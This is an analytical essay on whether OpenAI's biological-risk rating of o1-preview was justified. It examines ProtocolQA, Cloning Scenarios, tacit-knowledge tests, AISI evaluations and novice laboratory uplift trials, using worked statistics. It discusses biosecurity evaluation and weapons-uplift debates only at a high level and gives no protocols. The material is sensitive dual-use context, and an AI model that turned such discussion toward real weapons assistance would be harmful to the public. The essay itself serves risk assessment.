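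The second inference is much weaker. OpenAI wrote in January that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat. It had found that step-by-step methods and troubleshooting tips were already easy to find online, even though bioterrorism has been rare. It concluded that the main obstacles were more likely to be laboratory access or expertise in relevant fields. If so, finding information faster might make little difference.

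One reply to this objection is that information could matter more to experts than to everyone else. Medium is defined in terms of people who already have the expertise, and many of them also have access to a laboratory. Their remaining obstacles include planning time and details they don't know, and the six biologists said o1-preview helped with these. The tests can't settle whether the reply is right, because all of them ended with a written answer.

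OpenAI also drew on experts in international security to write prompts about planning real-world attacks by lone actors, groups and states. According to the same system card, o1-preview and o1-mini either refused the most serious prompts or didn't answer them well enough to help the attackers in question. This conflicts less with the finding on biology than it first seems to, because the prompts dealt with attacks in general and some of the results were refusals, whereas the biologists used a version of o1-preview without safety training. Still, it is a reason not to read "operational planning" as help with carrying out an attack. The evidence is about answering technical questions on how to create a threat.

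OpenAI's best defence is that the threshold for Medium is low. The definition doesn't require a measured increase in successful attempts, or even in test scores. The biologists reported faster searches and help with adapting protocols to new conditions, which closely matches the rationale OpenAI gave for the Medium level in 2023. All six said that o1-preview was useful beyond what the internet offered. The framework has no level between Low and Medium, so an advisory group that believed the biologists had little reason to choose Low.

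Medium was also the safer rating because, as OpenAI had argued in January, a missed danger can do far more harm than a false alarm. If OpenAI had wrongly rated o1-preview Low, it would have overlooked a warning about later models. A mistaken Medium would have done it much less harm, since the framework still allowed it to release the model.

On this evidence, Medium was a reasonable rating and Low would have been hard to defend, even though OpenAI had not measured how much the models helped. But while caution is a reason to rate the models at least Medium, it doesn't support OpenAI's claim that they were below High, because erring on the side of caution would have meant a higher rating.

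## Did the tests rule out a High rating?

The test results OpenAI published in September 2024 did not rule out a High rating. A model is rated High if it enables a person with basic training to create a threat or an expert to develop a novel one, and the results left both possibilities open. They also weren't evidence that o1-preview had reached High. OpenAI published better tests in December, which partly support the Medium rating.

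OpenAI argued that, for novices, the models cannot replace hands-on laboratory skills. The obvious way to check this is with a laboratory test. OpenAI was developing one with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, but released the models before finishing it. In the meantime it used three sets of multiple-choice questions. It called two of them an "early indicator of success with key wet lab tasks", and the third covered tacit knowledge and troubleshooting.

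### What a rule-out test has to do

Luca Righetti examined these three tests in his critique in autumn 2024. None of them measures whether a novice could make a weapon with the model's help. Righetti argued that such a test can still rule out the danger if it is clearly easier than helping a novice and the model clearly fails it, since the model would then presumably fail at the harder task too.

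Both conditions matter, as some invented numbers show. Suppose evaluators start with a 20% probability that a model can help novices, and suppose that a model that can't help them fails the test 70% of the time. If the test is clearly easier than the real task, a model that can help should rarely fail it, say 5% of the time. After a failure, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model can help novices as

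(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.02.

If the test is as hard as the real task, a model that can help might fail it half the time. The probability after a failure is then

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.15.

Failing the easy test cuts the probability from 20% to 2%, while failing the hard one cuts it only to 15%. Passing the easy test would raise it to 44%. That would be a reason for concern but far from proof, because a model can answer exam questions well and still guide a beginner poorly.

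Deciding whether a model has "clearly" failed requires a baseline, and Righetti used the scores of human experts. OpenAI's September card gives no expert scores for any of the three tests. The table compares the card's results with the expert scores that Righetti took from the creators of two of the tests.

| Test | Questions | GPT-4o | o1-preview, pre-mitigation | o1-preview, post-mitigation | Experts |
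|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 108 | 57.4% | 74.5% | 73.1% (final version: 81%) | About 79% |
| Cloning Scenarios | 33 | 39.4% | 39.4% | 36.4% | About 60% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Not published | 66.7% | 69.1% | 66.7% | Not published |

ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios are parts of LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions from the research organisation FutureHouse. Righetti disclosed that his employer, Open Philanthropy, had funded it. If anything, that gave him a reason to favour the tests, but he concluded that they couldn't support the claim OpenAI had based on them.

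### ProtocolQA

In ProtocolQA, the model reads a common laboratory protocol with a mistake or missing detail and must choose the right correction. Righetti thought the test was plausibly harder than many textbook exams and came fairly close to the tinkering that makes laboratory work difficult. But he placed it at the easier end of real laboratory skill, especially because it is multiple choice. A clear failure would therefore have been solid evidence that o1-preview couldn't help a novice much.

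o1-preview did not clearly fail the test. OpenAI's chart shows a version that was still in training, but OpenAI says in the text that the final version scored 81%. FutureHouse's experts, who could use the internet, scored about 79%, which OpenAI's card does not mention.

The two-point lead over the experts means nothing by itself. If the 108 questions are a random sample of all the questions one could write about protocols, the standard error of the final score is

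√(0.81 × 0.19 / 108) ≈ 0.038,

which gives a 95% margin of about 7 points either way. The model's true score could be anywhere from 74% to 88%, so 81% can't be told apart from 79%. The same is true of the near-final 73.1%, whose interval runs from about 65% to 81%.

A model would have to score about 70% or less to fall clearly below the experts on a test of this length. GPT-4o scored 57.4%. OpenAI could therefore have used ProtocolQA in August to help argue that GPT-4o was below High, but it couldn't use the test that way for o1-preview a month later.

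The comparison may even understate what o1-preview could do, because the experts could use the internet and it isn't clear whether the model could. Righetti suggested that the model might score higher with a web browser, or with a novice checking its answers.

### The tacit-knowledge test

OpenAI created the third set of questions with Gryphon Scientific. They cover the same five stages as the long written questions but focus on points where a lack of practical know-how would hold someone up. OpenAI wrote that the tacit-knowledge questions should be obscure to people outside the field, because answering them means tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people in the field. Only people who have tried a protocol should know the answers to the troubleshooting questions.

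If that description is right, the scores are surprising. GPT-4o and o1-preview learned mostly from text, yet both correctly answered about two thirds of the questions, whose answers are supposedly hard to find in print. The models may have eliminated implausible options, in which case the scores overstate how well they could answer a novice's open question. It's also possible that the answers are in print, or that a model can work them out from general principles, and either would make tacit knowledge a weaker barrier than OpenAI's description suggests. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

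OpenAI described o1-preview without safeguards as "non-trivially outperforming GPT-4o" on this test. The difference was 2.4 points, which Righetti called pretty trivial. The version with safeguards scored the same as GPT-4o. OpenAI did not say how many questions the test had. It would have needed about 2,900 for a 2.4-point difference to exceed the usual margin of error, assuming the two scores were independent. Comparing the models question by question would reduce that number, but OpenAI reported no such comparison.

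For the claim about novices, the more serious gap was the missing expert score. Experts might not have scored much higher than o1-preview's 69%, because specialists often disagree with the answer keys of difficult tests. Righetti pointed out that only 74% of the questions in the science benchmark GPQA had uncontroversially correct answers, and only 43% of the virology questions in another popular benchmark were free of errors. He wrote that if Gryphon's questions had similar problems, o1-preview might already have matched the experts, which turned out in December to be nearly true.

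He also warned that an average score can hide large differences between topics. A model might do badly on questions about one biological agent but very well on those about another, and someone planning an attack needs help with only one agent.

### Cloning Scenarios

Cloning Scenarios is the only one of the three tests on which o1-preview did clearly worse than experts. The questions describe experiments in several steps, in which a biologist copies and joins pieces of DNA, and the model has to work out some feature of the result, such as the length of the final strand. o1-preview without safeguards answered 13 of the 33 correctly, or 39.4%. The standard error is

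√(0.394 × 0.606 / 33) ≈ 0.085,

so the 95% margin is about 17 points either way, from 23% to 56%. That interval excludes both the experts' 60% and the 20% that random guessing would achieve, but neither by much.

With 15 correct answers instead of 13, the interval would have included the experts' score. OpenAI reported no result for the final version on this test. On ProtocolQA, the last stage of training added about eight points, equivalent to two or three questions here. The gap between o1-preview and the experts is probably real, and FutureHouse argued that its experts could have scored higher if they had tried harder, which would widen the gap. But with only 33 questions, a few different answers could change the result.

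Righetti also found it odd that four of the five models in OpenAI's chart scored exactly 39.4%. If the models were equally able and their results independent, at least four would match exactly less than 1% of the time. But all five answered the same questions, and OpenAI took each model's most common answer out of 32, which removes much of the random variation. Related models that find the same questions easy could well get identical scores, so the match doesn't prove a measurement error. Still, the test looks insensitive to differences in ability, since o1-preview scored the same as GPT-4o here but well above it on ProtocolQA.

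A larger problem is that Cloning Scenarios is probably no easier than helping a novice. According to Righetti, FutureHouse's experts needed specialised software, typically spent 10 minutes to an hour on a question, and still got four in ten wrong. FutureHouse designed the questions to test whether a model could help professional biologists with new research. Some CBRN threats involve no molecular cloning, and the cloning needed for others may be simpler than in these questions. A model could fail the test and still be good at telling a beginner why an experiment hadn't worked.

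So o1-preview clearly failed only the test that was least suited to ruling out a High rating. It did about as well as the experts on ProtocolQA, which was suitable, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell how well it had done on the tacit-knowledge test. Righetti praised OpenAI's Preparedness team for publishing enough to make his analysis possible, but he concluded that he couldn't tell whether o1-preview met the definition of High, and he wasn't sure that OpenAI could either.

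### Would biology software have changed the result?

The experts who answered the cloning questions had software for working with DNA sequences, and o1-preview had none. In November, the American and British governments' AI safety institutes published a joint evaluation in which the released version of o1-preview did have such software (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The evaluation was of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, and included o1-preview for comparison. The US institute ran the published biology tests and gave the models a Python interpreter, which lets a model write and run short programs, with packages for analysing sequences and simulating cloning.

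With these tools, o1-preview did significantly better on SeqQA, a set of 600 questions about reading and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. The tools had "no clear effect" on Cloning Scenarios. The Cloning Scenarios result supports OpenAI's Medium rating, because it suggests that o1-preview's low score wasn't due to the missing software.

This evidence is limited, though. The institutes had tuned their set-up mainly for Claude, and they warned that this could produce arbitrary differences between models. They also spent far less on running the models than a human would have cost for the same work, so the results may understate what a determined user could get. Righetti noted that an older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet seemed to score about 50% on the cloning questions, and took this as a sign that o1-preview might have room to improve. But with 33 questions, an 11-point difference could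 easily be chance.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) repeated the exercise with the full o1 in December, three months after the September card. Tools again made only a marginal difference to o1's single answers on the cloning questions, and its score remained below the expert level. But when the US institute asked o1 each question 20 times and took its most common answer, o1 with tools matched the experts. Ordinary software and repeated questions thus allowed a closely related model to close the only clear gap between o1-preview and the experts. This shows how much a score can depend on the set-up, though it doesn't prove that o1-preview could have done the same.

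Some developers try to allow for this. Righetti gave the example of Anthropic, which found that its Claude 3 models had not crossed an early-warning threshold but estimated a 30% chance that they would within three months as techniques improved. He also cited a Google team that raised GPT-4 Turbo's scores on a set of hacking tasks from roughly 5–25% to 75–100% by connecting it to specialised tools months after its release. OpenAI's September card for o1-preview contains no forecast like Anthropic's.

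### Experts or novices as the yardstick?

A High rating requires only that the model help a beginner enough, and an adviser can do that without being as good as an expert. Comparing the model with experts makes sense for a different question, which is whether it can replace one.

This makes it harder for a test to show that a model is safe. Suppose that novices with the internet would get 30% of the troubleshooting questions right, experts 80% and a model 60%. The model falls short of the experts but may still be very useful to the novices. To rule out that kind of help, the model would have to score no better than novices do without it. OpenAI published no novice scores for any of the three tests, so even with expert scores, readers couldn't measure how much a novice might gain.

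However, a model might have to be considerably more reliable to help a novice than to help an expert. An expert can discard the four wrong suggestions out of ten and use the rest, but a novice may not recognise bad advice, and following a wrong instruction can waste weeks of work or cause an accident. The gaps that outside scientists found in o1-preview's safety information would also be more dangerous to someone who didn't know what was missing.

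Which of these effects is stronger depends on how people work with the model, which multiple-choice tests don't measure. Righetti pointed out that novices did better with GPT-4o's help, even though the model apparently scored very low on its own. He argued that a novice working with a model might likewise solve the cloning problems piece by piece, even if the model couldn't solve them in one attempt.

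### The December re-tests

OpenAI answered part of this criticism in its system card for the full o1. It ran several new or revised tests, included o1-preview in most of them, and published expert scores for its laboratory questions for the first time. It said the card's o1-preview results came from the released version. The card's online edition, published alongside the PDF, also gives the scoring method for each test.

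| Test | Scoring | o1-preview | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | One written answer per question | Below the median expert; 8 points above GPT-4o | Median 42%, consensus 57% |
| BioLP-Bench | One written answer per question | 36% | Average 38.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Most common of 32 multiple-choice answers | Above the median expert, below the consensus | Median 57%, consensus 80% |

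The "consensus" is presumably the score the experts would get by pooling their answers. OpenAI did not define it.

#### Open-ended ProtocolQA

The new version of ProtocolQA is the best evidence OpenAI produced for keeping the models below High. OpenAI removed the answer options from the original 108 questions and asked for short written answers, which is closer to what happens when someone asks a chatbot for help. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience also answered the questions, and all the models scored below the median scientist.

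This test answers two of the objections to the September one, since it has an expert baseline and doesn't let the model pick from a list. It also suggests that the list had raised o1-preview's score. The model matched FutureHouse's experts when it had answer options, but scored below OpenAI's experts without them. The comparison is rough because the two groups of experts were different. But the US institute found something similar when it made 200 of the SeqQA questions open-ended. o1 and the other models generally did worse than on the multiple-choice versions, though many of o1's wrong answers were off by one.

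The result also gives some support to the argument about unreliable advice. A model that scores below 42% is wrong more often than right, at least on its first attempt, and a novice could spend a lot of time on its mistakes. But the median expert was also wrong more often than right, and people with that level of skill do train beginners. In a real laboratory, a novice can also try a suggestion, see whether it works, and ask again if it doesn't.

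#### BioLP-Bench

BioLP-Bench is a published set of questions in much the same format, in which the model must find the error in a protocol. OpenAI reported that its models "slightly underperform" the experts. Righetti had already cited nearly the same figures in the autumn and described o1-preview's score as essentially matching the experts'.

His description seems better for this purpose, because a rule-out test requires a clear failure, and 36% against 38.4% isn't one. The bar may also have been lower than LAB-Bench's, since the experts who averaged 38.4% were graduate students, whereas LAB-Bench's human scores came from people at doctoral level. GPT-4o had scored 17% in the results Righetti cited, so o1-preview doubled its predecessor's score and nearly reached the human average in one step.

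It isn't clear how much weight to give a score on either ProtocolQA or BioLP-Bench. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet on multiple-choice ProtocolQA (53% against 48%), but more than twice as high on BioLP-Bench (17% against 7.1%). Tests that are supposed to measure the same skill should not produce such different gaps. o1-preview also scored two or three points higher than the full o1 on BioLP-Bench.

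#### Tacit knowledge with a baseline

Readers in September had no expert baseline for the tacit-knowledge test, so they could not tell that a score of 69% was better than a typical expert's. OpenAI later reported that every model scored above the median expert (57%) and below the expert consensus (80%).

OpenAI took the most common of 32 answers from each model, which gave the models an advantage over any single expert, who answered once. Comparing the models' pooled answers with the experts' pooled answers is a fairer measure of knowledge, and there the experts clearly do better. But comparing a model's pooled answer with a single expert's is a reasonable measure of risk, because anyone can ask a chatbot the same question 32 times, while few novices could consult a panel of specialists.

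The median expert may have scored low partly because the questions are specialised. If only people in a particular field can answer them, an expert from a neighbouring field should do badly, and 57% could be the score of good scientists answering mostly outside their own areas. The consensus is then a better guide to what the right specialist would know. On this reading, o1-preview had broader practical knowledge than most individual experts but knew less than the right specialist would, which is still far from clearly failing.

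GPT-4o also beat the median expert, and OpenAI had rated it Low, so the company evidently did not think that such a score made a model dangerous. It may have been right, but a test that both a Low model and a Medium model pass can't be the reason for believing that either is below High.

OpenAI added 50 open-ended questions based on problems that virologists and molecular biologists had solved in their own careers. All the o1 models beat GPT-4o by at least 11 points, and the full o1 scored only slightly higher than o1-preview. OpenAI gave no human score for this set and treated the results as context.

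#### A virology test without a baseline

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, supplied 350 questions for a new test on troubleshooting virology experiments. o1 scored 59%, 18 points more than GPT-4o, but as with the September tests, OpenAI gave no expert score for comparison. OpenAI could not have run the full test on o1-preview, because some questions included images, which that model didn't accept.

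Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities in SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which appears to be a version of the same question set. That average isn't directly comparable with o1's 59%, because OpenAI used a format with one correct choice and the experts may have faced a harder one. But if specialists find the questions that difficult, the omission matters, because a reader who sees only "59%" is likely to misjudge it. When SecureBio later tested an unreleased OpenAI model, it gave the result as a percentile among human specialists who had taken the same test. With such a figure for o1, readers could have answered Righetti's question about the tacit-knowledge scores.

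#### Objections that remained

The December card addresses the complaint about missing baselines well, and open-ended ProtocolQA addresses the one about multiple choice. On that test o1-preview scored below experts, as OpenAI's rating would suggest. But it nearly matched experts on BioLP-Bench and outscored most of them on tacit knowledge.

OpenAI still had no published results from novices using o1-preview or o1, or from laboratory work. It ran the laboratory questions on models alone. It also left Cloning Scenarios, the test on which o1-preview had done worst compared with experts, out of the December list. Dropping the test was defensible because it suited the question poorly, but OpenAI didn't explain the decision. As with o1-preview, OpenAI ran the Preparedness tests on a near-final version of o1. This time it said that the later changes mostly improved how the model followed instructions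 and formats, and that the earlier results still applied.

The US institute's conclusion about o1 was more cautious than OpenAI's. US AISI and UK AISI wrote that, without better tests and data from laboratory studies with people, the US institute remained "uncertain" how o1's biological capabilities would translate into real-world risks. The same uncertainty applies to o1-preview, which performed about as well as o1 on most of these tests.

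The December results also came too late to justify the September decision, because OpenAI collected the expert scores afterwards, although they make it more likely that the decision was correct. If the Safety Advisory Group had unpublished expert scores in September, the card doesn't mention them.

### Novel threats

A model can also be rated High for helping experts develop novel threats. The September card has even less evidence on this criterion, since it lists no test designed to measure such help. OpenAI's argument about laboratory skills doesn't rule out a High rating here either, because an expert who wants to develop a new agent already has those skills.

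Two of the September results bear indirectly on this question. The o1 models did poorly on the ideation stage of the long written questions, and a model that is weak there is perhaps less likely to come up with a dangerous new idea. The other result comes from Cloning Scenarios, which FutureHouse built around the work professional biologists do when they develop something new. That makes the test more relevant to experts and novel threats than to beginners and known ones. o1-preview did worse on it than experts who had the proper software, so they could probably have learned little from the model about that part of the work. OpenAI did not use either result in this way.

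In December OpenAI directly tested whether o1 without safeguards could help to create novel chemical or biological threats. It hired biosecurity and chemistry experts from Signature Science, a company that works on national security and the life sciences, to devise scenarios and rate the model's performance against the framework's levels. They rated it Medium in 22 of the 34 scenarios, Low in 12, and High or Critical in none. The experts found that the model could effectively summarise the published literature on modifying and creating novel threats, but gave no significant help in designing new and feasible ones beyond what existing resources offer.

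This was a much better test for the purpose than any in September, because it involved relevant experts, a model without refusals and the framework's own scale. Design also comes before development, so a model that is no help with design seems unlikely to enable an expert to develop a new threat. That inference could be wrong, because an expert might bring their own design and want the model's help only with the practical problems of making it work.

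Zero High ratings out of 34 does not mean that the risk is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of everything an expert might try, the true share that deserved a High could still be as large as

1 − 0.05^(1/34) ≈ 0.084,

or about 8%, at the 95% confidence level. They weren't a random sample, of course. Experts who set out to find problems probably chose harder cases than average, which makes the result more reassuring than the 8% suggests. But OpenAI did not say how many experts took part, or how often they agreed. As in the tests of help for experts, there was no group working without the model, so "beyond existing resources" was the experts' opinion.

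The 22 Medium ratings are hard to interpret because the framework defines Medium as help with a known threat, while these scenarios concerned novel ones. The experts presumably meant that the model gave useful assistance but not enough to enable a new threat. If so, most of the scenarios were rated one level below High, and because the scale has no steps between the two levels, a reader can't tell how close any of them was to High.

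The exercise used o1, not o1-preview. Since o1 was the later model and did about as well or better on most of the biological tests, o1-preview was unlikely to be able to help with novel threats when o1 could not. OpenAI's claim that the September models were below High on this point is therefore probably true, but in September OpenAI had published almost nothing to support it.

### Tests of automation

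The remaining evaluation in the September card tests automation, which the framework mentions only at the Critical level. OpenAI gave its models a computer interface and three tasks a laboratory assistant might do: using a program that predicts protein structures, downloading a published genetic sequence and ordering synthetic DNA. It ran each task ten times with several set-ups, including a browser tool from the testing company Ranger.

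No model could complete all three tasks. o1-preview with safeguards found the sequence every time in one set-up, but never with Ranger's browser. With the browser, it placed the DNA order once in ten attempts, and it never completed the protein task. The older GPT-4 Turbo placed the order every time.

These tasks are better at ruling out full automation than the multiple-choice questions are at ruling out help to novices. Each task is a small, fairly easy part of the process, and a model can't complete the process unless it can do every part. But some of the failures clearly came from the set-up. The version of o1-preview without safeguards failed every task, including the one the safer version always completed, and safety training is unlikely to have made the model better at downloading files. Even so, the gap between these tasks and a complete synthesis was so wide in 2024 that better software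 would hardly have closed it.

OpenAI's conclusion that models could not yet automate such work is now out of date. In 2026, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* described a later OpenAI model that excelled at a range of such tasks, including reproducing published biological AI tools and running protein design workflows. For o1-preview, the automation tests were good evidence against a Critical rating, but they had little bearing on High, because a model that can't order DNA by itself can still tell a person how to do the rest of the work.

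## Is hands-on laboratory skill a barrier that AI models cannot lower?

OpenAI's argument that models "cannot replace" laboratory skills could mean that a model can't do the laboratory work itself, or that it can't coach a person through it. Only the claim about coaching supports OpenAI's finding on non-experts, and it is harder to check. Researchers can give a model an exam without human participants, but to find out whether it can teach someone to keep cells alive, they need a beginner, a laboratory and several weeks.

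### Can a model do the bench work?

In September 2024, o1-preview could not lower this barrier. It produced only text, and it rarely managed even to order DNA online. Since then, researchers have connected models to robots. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), which describes tests that combine biology with programming, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a protocol for joining pieces of DNA and ran it successfully on a liquid-handling robot. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a much larger project, in which GPT-5 helped to design more than 36,000 experiments for Ginkgo Bioworks's automated laboratory. The project cut the cost of making a test protein by 40%. The saving was not due to the model alone, because people chose the goal and set the limits, and Ginkgo's staff also improved some of the materials.

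The claim that AI "cannot replace" hands-on laboratory skill is therefore out of date for AI in general. But this changes little for the beginner in OpenAI's definition, who would find a model useful mainly for instruction. Someone who has just finished an introductory biology course is unlikely to own a robotic laboratory, and a company that rents one out can ask what the work is for.

### The argument over tacit knowledge

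A model's ability to teach laboratory work depends partly on how much of that work people can put into words. Many biosecurity specialists think a large part of it can't be. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) argues that an untrained person more often lacks skill than knowledge. Governments can keep nuclear weapons out of reach by controlling the material they are made from, but biological materials are abundant and the equipment is common. Skill in carrying out complex protocols, which people usually acquire through years of practice, is therefore one of the main barriers.

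Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that producing a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping for the best. According to the article, working out why a delicate experiment failed and fixing it next time is an essential skill that nobody can learn from a textbook alone.

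*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024) makes a broader version of the sceptical case. It argues that information is only one part of the chain that leads to an attack, and that no harm can follow until someone has physically tested and released something. It concludes that the public models of the time did not help anyone plan or carry out a biological attack meaningfully more than the internet did. This is a stronger claim than OpenAI's. If it is right, it also counts against the Medium rating, which OpenAI gave for help with planning.

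The best-known reply comes from the think tank RAND, in Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025). They argue that safety assessments give false comfort when they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. In an earlier version of the paper, they describe tacit knowledge as skills that people gain through hands-on experience and can't easily put into words, and say it is a mistake to assume that weapons development requires them. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. From this and other cases, they list the elements that make a technical project succeed and argue that a language model can describe these elements in words. They then questioned three models from 2024 about a demanding virology procedure and judged the guidance accurate.

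One of those models was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated Low. If Brent and McKelvey are right, OpenAI underrated its models even before o1-preview.

Their evidence has two gaps. The Norwegian case shows that someone can succeed without a teacher, but one success doesn't show how many others tried and failed, and he was working in chemistry rather than biology. The dialogues show that models can give instructions that knowledgeable people judge to be good, but no beginner followed those instructions in a laboratory.

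In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They don't deny that know-how matters, but they think that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills and that inexperience is therefore a weak safeguard.

Part of this disagreement is about what "tacit knowledge" means. It can refer to a steady hand, an eye for unhealthy cells, or a fact that specialists know but have not published. A model that knows such a fact can pass it on. OpenAI assumed this in its framework, where the definition of Medium lists tacit knowledge among the things a model might give an expert. OpenAI's multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge also covered only unpublished facts, since nobody can write an exam question about something that can't be put into words. No written test measures a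 steady hand or a trained eye, which are what "hands-on" skill ordinarily means.

### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

The same limit applies to the most widely used test in this area, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test of 2025. It consists of difficult questions about virology lab methods and failed experiments, and excludes explicitly hazardous material. The Hindustan Times article gives the number of questions as 322, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a newer AI model, gives 279, of which 172 require images. o1-preview did not accept images, so it could not have attempted most of the test, and a beginner could not have shown it a photograph of a failed experiment.

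The latest models score between 55% and 61% on their own, compared with an average of 22% for expert virologists, according to the Hindustan Times. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialities.

In a study by the company Scale AI that the Hindustan Times also cites, novices who took the test with a model's help scored 28%. That is above the experts' average, though the two groups may not have faced the same questions. The latest models score about twice as high without a human. Some of this difference may be because the study used older models, but some novices presumably asked the wrong questions or rejected correct answers. In OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o, by contrast, novices apparently scored much higher than the model did alone. A model's own score can therefore overestimate or underestimate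 what a beginner will achieve with it.

On computer-based tasks, AI models can still help novices much more than the internet alone does. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study with eight sets of such tasks in which novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. Whether OpenAI's premise holds depends on how much of that gain carries over to laboratory work.

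### The Los Alamos trial

OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced a study of this question in July 2024, two months before o1-preview came out. Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024) described a first experiment in which AI would help someone who might not be skilled in molecular biology do basic laboratory tasks. OpenAI planned to use GPT-4o with its vision and voice features. In its own announcement, Los Alamos said earlier experiments had tested written work, not bench work.

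When volunteers tried the plan, they found the video and audio distracting and mostly used text instead. The model also kept generating instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. So the team switched to the full o1 and encouraged participants to use its "deep research" mode. That seemed to solve the problem, although people complained that o1's long answers slowed them down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues published the results in December 2025, fifteen months after the release of o1-preview. They recruited ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience and randomly assigned five to use the internet and five to use the internet plus o1. Each participant had two attempts at a three-day task, which was to get bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin.

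On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempt, four people with o1 had finished and three without it. Chemical analysis confirmed the product for three people with o1 and two without it.

These differences are too small to mean anything. Five of the ten participants had a confirmed success. If o1 made no difference, and those five would have succeeded in either group, the probability that three or more of them would land in the o1 group by chance is

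(100 + 25 + 1) / 252 = 0.5,

where 252 is the number of ways to choose five people out of ten, and the numbers on top count the ways to get three, four and five successes in the o1 group. Random assignment would produce a result at least this favourable to o1 half the time. For the first attempt the probability is about 26%. With groups this small, only a gap of four people would have been statistically significant.

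The comparison had other weaknesses. Experts offered to help participants who got stuck, including with writing another prompt, so both groups had some human coaching. The task was also manageable with the internet alone, which left little room for o1 to make a difference. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They call the trial a pilot and say its results are "consistent with" uplift, though the results are equally consistent with no uplift. Five months earlier, Los Alamos National Laboratory had made a stronger claim in *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), saying that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors".

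This appears to be the laboratory work that OpenAI said was in development when it released o1-preview. Waiting for it would not have settled the rating. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such trials take too long to run for every new model, and recommend running a few large ones that researchers could use to develop cheaper tests. That is a fair defence of OpenAI's decision not to wait, but it does not justify OpenAI's confidence in writing "cannot".

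### A trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest and longest of its kind. Luca Righetti, one of the paper's two senior authors, had criticised OpenAI's multiple-choice tests in 2024 and had since moved to METR. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI helped to found, and the paper thanks OpenAI staff, among others, for help with the design. The funders had no authority over the design.

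The participants were mostly undergraduates, half of them from biological fields, and none had more than two weeks of experience with the main techniques. They were close to the person with basic training in OpenAI's definition of High. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including o3 and, towards the end, GPT-5. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in.

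Participants then worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks used harmless materials and together stood in for the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols, and had to work out the method, pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the machines without a teacher. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

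The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | P value (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) | 0.025 |

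The models made no detectable difference to the main result. They may have helped with cell culture, where the group with models succeeded about six days earlier and in fewer attempts. But Hong and colleagues tested four separate tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. With the correction OpenAI had used in its GPT-4 study, even the p-value of 0.025 would be above the significance threshold of 0.0125.

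#### How much uplift does the result exclude?

The trial provides limited evidence because only nine of 153 people succeeded. When Hong and colleagues planned it, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would finish. Outside experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

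Suppose someone thought beforehand that the models were equally likely to double the odds or to have no effect. A trial like this would miss a doubling 64% of the time, and would find nothing significant at least 95% of the time if there was no effect. After a non-significant result, the probability that the models double the odds is still about

0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 0.40.

For a tripling, the same calculation gives 22%. This slightly understates the evidence, because it counts only the lack of a significant improvement, when the group with models did worse than the other group. Even so, the 5.2% and 6.6% are weak evidence on their own.

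Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that the effect is positive at 85.5%. Participants with AI access also got further in the tasks they didn't finish, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked in the study. Hong and colleagues chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than a planned one, but it makes better use of the data.

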